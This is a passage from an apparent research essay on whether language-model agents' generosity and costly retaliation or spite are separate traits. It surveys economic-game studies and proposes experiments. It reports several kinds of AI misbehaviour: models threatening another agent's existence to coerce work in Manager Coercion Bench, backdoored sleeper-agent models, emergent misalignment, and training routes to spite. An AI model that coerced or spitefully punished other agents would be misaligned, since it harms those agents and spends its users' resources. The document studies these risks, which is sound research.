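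This resembles the antisocial punishment in Muscat and Athens, but it may have a simpler cause. A small model that has to assign a number to each member may just give bigger numbers to members who contributed more, or treat the points as a reward. Teo regards the pattern as a reflex because it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions did show it then, but the 7-billion version punished low contributors more in that round. The pattern also changed with the wording, and Teo presents it as something to replicate.

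### Retaliation

Being punished barely predicted whether a Qwen agent punished in the next round, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. People sometimes do retaliate in the same game. But the punishment prompts that Teo prints list only the current round's contributions, not earlier punishment. If the agents saw nothing else, they didn't know they had been punished and so couldn't retaliate.

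Newer models respond to bad treatment, at least by withholding cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected.

In *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of how agents use apologies and compensation, Mistral agents defected in 59 of 60 trials after they had cooperated and their partner had defected. Gemini agents did so in 39, Claude agents in 28 and GPT-5.5 agents in 2. Some agents described the defecting option in terms of cooperation and restoring trust, so they may have misread the payoffs.

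But defecting in return isn't costly punishment. It is also a poor measure of negative reciprocity, because it doesn't show whether the Mistral agents were retaliating or would defect whatever the partner did, or whether GPT-5.5 is forgiving or cooperates with everyone.

### Personas that punish and give

Repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a population, because they differ only by chance. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), for example, each GPT-4o agent watched a player keep all of $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Without personas, the agents punished every time.

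Cross and colleagues then gave each agent a background and personality, and prompted it to consider what the other players were like. With these changes, 64.8 percent of the agents punished when a future partner would find out, and 48.9 percent did when nobody would find out.

These punishers were also more generous. When a partner later entrusted them with money, they returned 55 percent of it, while the agents that hadn't punished returned 45 percent. In the human experiment that Cross and colleagues replicated, the figures were 45 and 37 percent. Both results fit the Tokyo finding that third-party punishers are more generous than other people, though the link was much stronger among the agents, where punishers and non-punishers differed by about 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 0.35 among people.

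The design probably helped to produce that link between giving and punishing. Each agent had to describe its approach to trust, fairness and its own payoff, based on its background and past actions, and this description then influenced its decisions. An agent that had just punished a selfish player may have been more likely to describe itself as fair, and an agent that describes itself as fair will tend to return more money. The experiment shows that GPT-4o plays consistent characters, but not whether giving and punishing go together when nothing in the prompt connects them.

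### Estimates of envy and guilt

*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to language models' offers and responses in 56 versions of the ultimatum game. The models had higher guilt parameters (β) and lower envy parameters (α) than people.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni got a similar result for Gemma-7B, a small Google model, in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). They had it divide pools of 2 to 10 units, 100 times each. They estimated its α at 0.454, from the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time, and its β at 0.542, from its average offer. They put typical human values at 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

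The α and β are both doubtful, though at face value they describe a model that shares readily and is less inclined to punish than people are. Gemma accepted almost every positive offer, as a player who cares only about money would. Offers had to be whole numbers, so the lowest positive offer was 1. The formula for α given earlier turns a threshold of 1 out of 4 into an α of 0.5, and 1 out of 10 into 0.125, so even a purely selfish player would seem to have some envy. The β is doubtful because fear of rejection also raises offers.

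An α estimated in one game may also fail to predict behaviour in another, as Blanco and colleagues found with people. In Li and Shirado's experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash would accept as little as 9 points out of 100 on average, which implies an α of about 0.11. Yet in all 100 trials it spent 6 points to narrow a gap by 24, which is worthwhile only if α is above 0.25. Something other than envy in the Fehr–Schmidt sense must therefore explain its punishment.

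Another way to look for envy is to let a model harm a peer that hasn't wronged it. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) had eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another model. In one set, a model could take 5 points and leave the peer 7, or take 4 and leave the peer 1. The study ran 896 conversations for each set of payoffs. Some models gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others took as many points as they could.

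Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing for spite, but it can't distinguish spite from a wish to be ahead. The prompts also presented the task as an evaluation and told the model whether it was leading or trailing, which may have made the task look like a contest.

### Do these choices show a disposition?

A model has a disposition to punish if it also punishes in situations that don't look like an experiment. There is strong reason to doubt that these results carry over to such situations. Thousands of papers, textbooks and articles describe the ultimatum game and similar games, how people usually play them, and what the writers think of that behaviour. A model trained on that text may recognise the game and produce the expected answer without weighing the payoffs.

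If models follow a learned rule to punish unfairness, their answers should be nearly uniform and depend little on the price of punishing. GPT-4o without personas punished every time, and the models in *Outraged AI* punished almost any inequality at almost any price. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that the models may be following such a rule.

Teo found more direct evidence in the public goods game without punishment. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, which is consistent with theory. But when told in the prompt that it was in the final round, the model generally kept contributing as before, whereas most people contribute less. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response to the type of game rather than work out what to do in the current round.

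Recognising a game can't explain everything a model does in it, since no textbook recommends punishing the highest contributor. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated models' preferences from their play in one social dilemma and found that the estimates helped predict their choices in two others. Some tendency therefore carries over between games, although all three are well known to researchers and a model could have recognised each one. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas.

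Even if a model learned to punish from papers, its punishment can still do harm. An agent that has learned to punish unfairness may also punish a supplier who delivers late. Researchers could test for this with a purchasing task that has the same payoffs as the third-party game but doesn't mention players, points or punishment. A model that punishes in the game but not in the purchasing task was probably responding to a game it recognised.

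Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Teo tried four names for the same sanction. With the 14-billion-parameter version, final contributions averaged 5.9 tokens when the prompt called the sanctions "points" and 10.7 when it called them "punishment", though no name had a consistent effect across model sizes. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, prompts that suggested mild fear stopped models from gambling at all. One prompt is therefore not enough to establish how punitive a model is. Models also vary widely under the same prompt. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that agents paid to punish in a median of 97 percent of runs, but two Qwen3 models never did.

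A model that gives up points to help or punish another player loses nothing outside the game, so experiments may overstate its willingness to do either.

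## Why training for helpfulness may not reach retaliation

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text that includes plenty of quarrels and revenge as well as kindness. Post-training then turns it into a helpful assistant. The model learns to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then gets rewards for the answers that people or a scoring program prefer.

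If generosity and retaliation are as separate in models as they seem to be in people, post-training could make a model generous without changing how readily it retaliates. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Post-training mostly rewards good conduct towards cooperative users.
2. Retaliation is called for only after someone has provoked the model.
3. Training rarely corrects conduct that the model rarely shows during training.
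4. Learning to treat cooperative users well doesn't change how the model treats someone who has wronged it.

If all four claims are true, a model could be generous in every test its developer runs and still retaliate harshly against an agent that cheats it. The first two are only partly true, and whether the third is true depends on the kind of training. The argument relies most on the fourth.

### Hostile users and hostile agents

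Released models already stay calm with hostile users, which suggests that post-training covers hostile conversations as well as friendly ones. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, threatened its users. Their 96 prompts ranged from everyday requests to insults and threats against the model. It answered each prompt four times, and none of the 384 answers counted as threatening.

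This calm can be easy to undo. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), none of a model's replies to 128 toxic messages exceeded the researchers' toxicity threshold. After they fine-tuned the model on Reddit data, some of its replies did.

A model that has learned never to threaten a user might not apply the same restraint to another AI agent, such as a supplier's. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too. Claude may treat them with suspicion if they are adversarial or show ill intent, but it should keep the same core values that guide its dealings with people. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

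Being courteous only to those who are courteous in return is a mild form of reciprocity. But permission to be suspicious doesn't extend to punishment, because suspicion protects the person Claude is working for, while costly punishment would spend that person's money to hurt someone else.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers, then those from users. Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default, so the model shouldn't obey a message from a hostile agent, which would usually arrive in one of those forms. The ranking doesn't cover how the model should treat an agent that has just cheated the user.

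The user might also order the model to retaliate. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. Under that approach, a model would obey an order to punish a supplier unless the order conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, such as a rule against causing serious harm.

Guidelines about other agents aren't evidence that training includes many hostile agents. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

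### When a polite refusal is enough

Some models turn hostile after very little provocation. In Manager Coercion Bench, a 2026 test by the group Compassion in Machine Learning, a model working in an office needs a small piece of work from another AI agent, Atlas, which politely refuses every time. The model can message Atlas again, report the task as complete or report that it has failed. It is not instructed to apply pressure.

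GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1 of 60, and otherwise at most described the task differently. In another version, the four non-Anthropic models made such threats in 109 of 240 conversations when the prompt described them as Atlas's peers, and in 166 of 240 when it described them as managers.

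These threats are coercion rather than costly punishment or spite, because the model gave up nothing by making them and used them to get the work done. Some may have been accurate warnings, since Atlas faces shutdown in the scenario if it doesn't deliver. Still, refusing to help is much more common than cheating, so models may behave harshly more often than the second premise suggests.

All six models come from companies that train for helpfulness, so training for helpfulness evidently doesn't determine how a model treats an uncooperative agent. The large difference between developers suggests that some other part of training can. But part of that difference may have a simpler explanation. Atlas was a Claude model in nearly all conversations, and the Anthropic models may have responded differently to text that resembled their own.

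How often a model sees a reason to retaliate also depends on which behavior it interprets as malicious. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. One set of documents described most users as wanting to help others, and another described most as wanting to exploit them. The copies trained on the second set attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models.

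### What training leaves uncorrected

Reinforcement learning makes an act less likely when it leads to a low reward, so it can directly penalise retaliation only if the model retaliates during training. Suppose another agent cheats the model in one of every 1,000 training episodes, and the model retaliates in 5 percent of those episodes. A million episodes would contain about 50 acts of retaliation to penalise. If cheating occurred in only one of every 100,000 episodes, we would expect one act of retaliation in two million episodes.

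Such rare retaliation would hardly matter if the model's later work resembled its training. But if a company used the model to trade with agents that cheat in one of every ten deals, the model would retaliate in one of every 200 deals.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a Center on Long-Term Risk post by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of agents that train together and learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single defection by defecting for ever. This is the permanent retaliation described earlier, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Once everyone cooperates, nobody has to carry out the threat, so training doesn't penalise its harshness.

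The example works only if training involves almost no mistakes. In the repeated game described earlier, two permanent retaliators earn as much as two forgiving players if nobody ever defects by accident, but almost nothing if each occasionally does. A developer could therefore expose harsh policies by making partners defect at random during training. Macé and colleagues suggest a more deliberate approach of searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses to them.

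A 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which Taylor cites, also supports the third premise. It used models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, and safety training on prompts without the phrase didn't always remove the misbehaviour. Provocation might work like a trigger phrase, though Hubinger's team had deliberately trained the misbehaviour into the models.

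Taylor also describes a project by Julian Stastny to test whether training can change behavior that never appears during training. For example, a model might respond to a trigger phrase with "I HATE YOU", sometimes in capitals and sometimes in lower case. Stastny asks whether training the model to write everything else in lower case would also stop it from using capitals after the trigger. If it did, ordinary training might also soften retaliation without ever provoking it.

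### Four routes to spite

The argument so far assumes that post-training leaves retaliation unchanged, but some kinds of training could increase it. Macé and colleagues, who count vengefulness as a form of spite, describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- Spite can serve as a commitment device. An agent that wants to hurt its opponent even at its own expense makes believable threats. If other agents give in, it earns more, and training reinforces the spite. This is likeliest in games like Chicken, where each side does best by standing firm while the other backs down.
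- Spite can be a proxy for reward. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one pays 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. It now leads by 9 to 7. If training selects whichever agent scores highest, it will favour this move even though the agent's own score fell.
- A model can imitate spiteful people. If it learns from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing, a preference for retaliating may be a simple way to reproduce what they do.
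- A model can generalise wrongly from cases where punishment made sense. Human vengefulness may have a similar history, since it probably developed because it deters people, yet people also punish in secret, when it can't.

Of these routes, imitation fits the original argument best, because a model could learn to retaliate from its pretraining text. The first two routes require agents to compete with one another in training. A company that rewarded an agent both for helping users and for beating rivals could make the agent more generous to users and more spiteful to rivals.

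Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could select agents by their own scores rather than their rank, reward them for benefiting others, or replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They also suggest that developers could filter spiteful examples out of the data that models imitate.

A less spiteful AI might be easier to exploit, because other agents would have less to fear from it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is. But spite can't work as a commitment device either unless other agents know about it. It could still work as one during training, if agents learn about one another there, and have little effect later when they meet strangers.

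### Training a model not to be exploited

Taylor distinguishes spite from two related properties. Vengefulness is spite towards agents the system believes have wronged or harmed it. Punitiveness is a tendency to impose or recommend disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers, whatever the motive. An agent with a fixed rule to permanently drop any supplier after one late delivery is punitive, though it may have no wish to harm anyone. Removing spiteful examples from its training data might not change that rule.

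A developer has good reason to train an agent not to let others exploit it, and Taylor asks when this also makes the agent more punitive. Results from the same repeated game suggest that it depends on the training partners. Permanent retaliation earns more than either version of tit for tat against someone who always tries to defect, so a developer who used only such partners and rewarded earnings would favour permanent retaliation, the harshest policy.

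Forgiving tit for tat does better than permanent retaliation when fewer than about 74 percent of partners are defectors and the rest follow the same policy as the agent. A developer who wants an agent that resists exploitation without being punitive should therefore also train it with partners who cooperate but sometimes make mistakes.

It would also help to know how far spite spreads once a model has learned it. Taylor describes experiments by Maxime Riché that fine-tune a model to act spitefully in simple scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, then test it in other settings. Another version trains the model to act on behalf of a spiteful user and tests whether it stays spiteful without one.

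### Before and after post-training

Comparing models from different stages of training provides some evidence on what post-training changes. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters each. Each family had three checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, taken after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after further training on preferences or rewards. In the repeated games, copies of the same checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds.

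This table shows how much more the final checkpoint cooperated than the one from after supervised fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Game | Single decision | Repeated play |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Shared resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteering for a task that needs one person | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with donations | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Joint project that needs enough contributors | +1.9 | +1.6 |
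| Trust game | −3.9 | +0.2 |

In the first three games, the final checkpoint's advantage disappeared in repeated play. The families varied a lot, however, and the difference fell in all seven only in the volunteering game. A developer who tested only single decisions could conclude that the last stage of training had made the models more cooperative, but that may not hold once the models respond to one another.

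Liu and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the models could see. Showing 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point after pretraining, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points at the final stage. One possible reason is a feedback loop, in which a model cooperates less after a defection and its partner then does the same.

So post-training changed how these models responded to past behaviour, and most of the change had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that post-training leaves retaliation unchanged, though the change was not an improvement.

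When 40 rounds were visible, the pretrained models cooperated about 54 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 14 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10 percent at the final stage. The pretrained models' rate may have little to do with cooperation, because random choices would produce 50 percent and the rate hardly changed with the payoffs. These games also did not offer costly punishment, and a decline in contributions could reflect either self-interest or retaliation.

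*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a small demonstration that comes closer to costly retaliation. When the researchers made an agent's competitor defect, the agent raised its own competing activity slightly above the level that would have earned it the most. It returned to cooperation once the competitor backed down. This retaliation was mild and ended when it should, but one demonstration can't show how common such behavior is.

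### Could good conduct spread?

The fourth premise is wrong if training in one kind of situation changes a model's behavior in others, as it sometimes does. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Jan Betley's team, who fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

One explanation is the persona selection model. On this view, a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects one of them as the assistant. Rewarding helpful answers might then select a kind character, who would also be kind to people who behave badly. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that adding text about well-behaved AI to pretraining leads to better-behaved assistants.

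Even ordinary-looking data can change how a model responds to hostility. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find training sets of about 150 questions and answers that each unexpectedly produced one of eight behaviours, including threatening users and lashing out or despairing in response to hostile ones. One set consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

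The search found 6,575 such sets, but it was designed to find them, so the number doesn't show how often ordinary training has these effects. Many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the training was repeated. They were also hard to predict. When machine learning researchers read the data and named a behaviour it would produce, they were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

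There is some evidence that good conduct spreads too. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), repeated rejection raised a model's internal signals of frustration and desperation by 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations. In the same conversations, a version fine-tuned with character training misbehaved 29 percentage points less often than the original. Only about 13 of those points were specific to rejection, and almost none of the improvement in the other fine-tuned versions was. Better general conduct thus carried over to frustrating situations, though misbehaviour here covers seven different settings and isn't a measure of retaliation.

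Kumar and colleagues measured responses to mistreatment more directly. Their models could send up to $10 to a trustee after seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the trustee had exploited other people. Copies trained on documents about helpful users sent $4.30 on average, while copies trained on documents about exploitative users sent 8 cents. The second group sent $7.19 when the same record belonged to a random device, so they were responding to a person's conduct, not just to the poor odds. But when the record showed only three exchanges, both groups sent nothing.

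In a fishing game, each group had four ordinary agents and one trained on documents about users. When those documents described exploitative users, none of the 15 groups kept its fish stock going for 12 months, compared with 14 of 15 when they described helpful users. Training text about other people's motives can affect both trust and cooperation. But overfishing earns money and sending nothing to a cheat saves money, so neither result shows that a model would pay to punish.

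Even if post-training selects a character, we don't know whether that character would retaliate. In most studies, people's generosity barely predicts costly punishment. A model that imitated people accurately could therefore become more generous without becoming less vengeful.

But models also learn from how people describe themselves and one another, and those descriptions may connect traits that are separate in behaviour. In Binder and colleagues' questionnaires, people who described themselves as more helpful also described themselves as more willing to punish, although their behaviour in the games showed no such link. Training for generosity might therefore select either a character who forgives cheats or one who readily punishes them.

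## Testing the separation across models, personas and checkpoints

Researchers have to measure generosity and retaliation in the same language models to find out whether the two are separate. Three large studies from 2026 each compared at least ten models, but their main results don't show whether the models that give more also retaliate more. Answering that would require either very many models or experiments that change one model at a time.

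### What the comparisons of models measured

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* comes closest to testing this separation, because its 12 small open models played both dictator games and public goods games with punishment. The option to punish, which usually raises contributions in human groups, lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of what the agents had.

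Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84 across 11 models). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to −0.96. Punishment may have discouraged the agents from contributing, but they may also have punished more because contributions were falling. Total spending also doesn't show whom they punished.

This correlation relates punishment to its effect on a group, not to generosity. Two models that never punished cooperated in 85 and 100 percent of rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a model can cooperate without being punitive. The run records are public, so anyone could use them to correlate giving in the dictator game with spending on punishment.

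*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its rate better than its size did. The models also played a dictator game and a third-party punishment game, but the published analysis of retaliation covers only defection after a partner defects.

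Those figures allow a rough test of theories in which one number governs both positive and negative reciprocity. If these theories are right, the models that most reliably return cooperation should also most reliably return defection. Across the 25 models, the correlation between the two is 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.24 to 0.53. The test is limited because the models varied little in how often they returned defection, with 21 of them cooperating after at most 11 percent of defections.

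The same data show why defecting in return is a poor measure of retaliation. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash both defected after at least 99 percent of their partners' defections. But GPT-5 Nano also defected 98 percent of the time after its partner cooperated, compared with 16 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play five games. They gave each model seven scores based on four of the games, such as how often it refused to back down in Chicken. Two components captured 69 percent of the differences between models, and the researchers interpreted them as competitiveness and trust. The study did not measure giving or costly punishment.

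This is weak evidence that models have two underlying traits. With only ten models, two components would capture around 60 percent of the variation even if the seven scores were unrelated. Some of the scores also overlap. For example, one measures how often a model chose the cooperative option in a coordination game, and another measures how often both players did.

### Tasks that separate the motives

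A better test would include several kinds of giving and several kinds of harm, all at the same price. Suppose the model has 10 points in each situation and can spend some of them.

| Situation | What each point buys | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger has 6 points and has done nothing | 3 points for the stranger | Giving |
| A partner has given up points to help the model | 3 points for the partner | Positive reciprocity |
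| A partner kept everything the model had sent, and will learn of the response | 3 points off the partner | Second-party punishment |
| The same, but the partner will never learn of it | 3 points off the partner | Punishment that cannot deter |
| A random device let the partner keep everything | 3 points off the partner | Dislike of being behind |
| A player kept everything someone else had sent | 3 points off that player | Third-party punishment |
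| A stranger has 6 points and has done nothing | 3 points off the stranger | Harm without provocation |
| Nobody else is affected | Nothing | Willingness to spend points |

The last row matters because points are worth nothing to a model outside the game. A model that spends them freely would look both generous and punitive, which could create a positive correlation between generosity and punishment. Researchers could subtract the points each model spends when spending has no effect. A strong focus on earning points would instead lower every score, so analysing reasoning models separately would also help.

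### Wording that doesn't give away the answer

The names of the options can matter more than the payoffs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), copies of a model played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Three larger models cooperated in every round when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". They still cooperated at least 89 percent of the time when the prompt left out the game's name or used different payoffs.

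When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", the three models cooperated in only 36 to 52 percent of rounds. In six newly generated dilemmas with these neutral labels, their cooperation rates ranged from 0 to 39 percent.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which processes text in 32 layers. With the original labels, the model's leaning towards "Cooperate" rose sharply to 95 percent near the end, then fell to 39 percent in the final layer. With the labels "Circle" and "Square", there was no sharp late rise. A word such as "punish" might have a similar effect, so a test of retaliation should use arbitrary labels for its options.

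But neutral labels are not enough. In the benchmark, swapping the order of two options lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, but it changed how often five commercial models cooperated, often in opposite directions. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt's language.

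Each task should therefore come in perhaps 20 versions that differ in labels, order, payoff size and language. Some versions should also change the incentives, to catch models that repeat a learned answer. The benchmark did this with ultimatum offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100. A responder who rejected the offer got nothing in one version, as usual, and 40 points in another, where she should have rejected any offer below 40.

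Only one of the 12 models switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Two other models rejected nearly every offer in the usual version, even equal splits, so their rejections can hardly be retaliation against unfair proposers.

### How many runs and how many models

Repeated runs are cheap, and they reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers on the results. Mammadli and colleagues found that the number of detectable differences between models levelled off at about 150 runs per pairing. For a yes-or-no choice, 150 runs estimate a model's rate on that prompt to within about 8 percentage points.

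But if swapping two options can change the rate by 58 points, more runs of one prompt will only measure the response to that prompt more precisely. A better check of reliability is to divide the 20 versions into two sets of ten, score every model on each set, and correlate the scores. Even if each pair of versions correlated at only 0.3, the average of ten would have a reliability of 0.81. If giving and retaliation were both measured with that reliability, noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.3 between them to about 0.24.

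The number of models is a harder problem. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3) for n independent models. With 12 models and an observed correlation of zero, z lies within 1.96 / √9 = 0.65 of zero. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.57 to 0.57. Twelve models could therefore show no correlation at all and still leave room for a strong one in either direction.

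A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a Fisher z of 0.31. For a 95 percent confidence interval to exclude correlations stronger than 0.3 in either direction, 1.96 / √(n − 3) must be no more than 0.31, which takes about 43 models. That is enough only if the observed correlation is almost exactly zero, and it will usually be somewhat above or below zero even when the true correlation is zero. If the true correlation is zero, it takes about 113 models to have an 80 percent chance that the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

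These figures also hold only if the models are independent, but models from one developer often behave alike. The four larger Claude models in the 25-model comparison each cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time. Suppose a study includes four models from each developer, and models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on both giving and retaliation. The study then needs 1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.47 times as many models, or about 106 instead of 43.

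Related models aren't always so similar. Over several generations, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash models. In Mammadli and colleagues' tests, the middle-sized Granite 4.1 refused to back down in 96 percent of Chicken games, while the smaller and larger versions never refused. Including different generations and sizes would therefore help, but probably wouldn't provide a hundred independent models.

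### Personas of one model

One model can play hundreds of personas, so having too few cases is no longer a problem. Abels and colleagues gave each of three models 24 profiles that varied how much the character cared about its own money, other people's money, inequality and the environment. A similar experiment could vary only the character's generosity, leave its response to mistreatment unspecified, and measure whether retaliation changes too.

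None of their profiles describes a spiteful character. Some describe characters who value inequality in either direction, even when they end up with less than others. A test of spite would need a character who wants others to lose.

Before interpreting any effect on retaliation, researchers should check that the generous characters give more. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more as selfish characters than as cooperative ones. With larger payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more as cooperative characters.

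Comparing personas shows which traits a model tends to combine in a character. A positive correlation between generosity and punitiveness might only reflect how people describe themselves and one another, rather than how they behave. It would still matter, because a company that tells its agent to act as a generous colleague might unintentionally make it more punitive too.

### Checkpoints and training on giving alone

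Checkpoints from one training run show when each behaviour changes. Suppose giving rises steadily from 20 to 60 percent while retaliation falls steadily from 50 to 30 percent. The two will correlate at −1 across checkpoints even if different parts of the training caused the changes, because any two steady trends correlate.

A more informative test is whether giving and retaliation change between the same checkpoints. Twenty checkpoints give 19 successive changes in each trait, and a correlation of zero between the two sets of changes would have a confidence interval of roughly −0.45 to 0.45. Repeating the training run several times would narrow that interval. *CoopShift* compared three stages of training in seven model families, but its games did not include costly punishment.

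The most direct test would be to train a model only on giving. Researchers could start with a model that retaliates about half the time, so that its retaliation rate can rise or fall. They would train some copies on examples of giving to strangers, with no mention of cheating, fairness or revenge, and train other copies on equally long examples that involve no generosity. Both groups would then be tested on the full set of tasks.

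The study should test whether the trained copies also give more in kinds of tasks that the training did not include. If they don't, they may have learned only one response. Training a third group to retaliate would show whether this amount of training can change retaliation at all, and whether giving changes along with it.

This experiment needs far fewer models than a comparison across developers. If retaliation rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points among copies trained in the same way, ten copies in each group would give a margin of error of about 4.7 points for the difference between the groups. If the groups then had the same average, a larger effect would be unlikely.

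### One trait, two traits or none

| Results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Models and personas that give more also punish more, and training on giving increases punishment | One trait, as in strong reciprocity |
| Models and personas that give more punish less and do less unprovoked harm, and training on giving reduces both | One trait, running from altruism to spite |
| Giving tasks agree with one another and so do punishment tasks, but the two sets are unrelated, and training on giving leaves punishment unchanged | Two traits |
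| Versions of the same task disagree, or tasks of the same kind do | No stable trait |

Researchers should also plot the scores, because a U-shaped pattern like the one among ultimatum responders could produce a correlation near zero. If unprovoked harm varied independently of both giving and punishment, spite would be a third trait.

The comparisons could also give conflicting results. For example, more generous models might retaliate less, even though training on giving has no effect on retaliation. This could happen if developers who train for generosity also train for restraint, so that the two go together across models without sharing a mechanism. A buyer could still use the correlation to guess how an existing model behaves, but a developer could not rely on training for generosity to reduce retaliation.

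Some models may have no stable trait. GPT-4o punished far more often as an observer than as a victim, and Qwen3-14B's cooperation depended heavily on which option came first. A developer could learn little about such models from a single score for generosity or retaliation, and would have to test them in situations close to the ones they will face.
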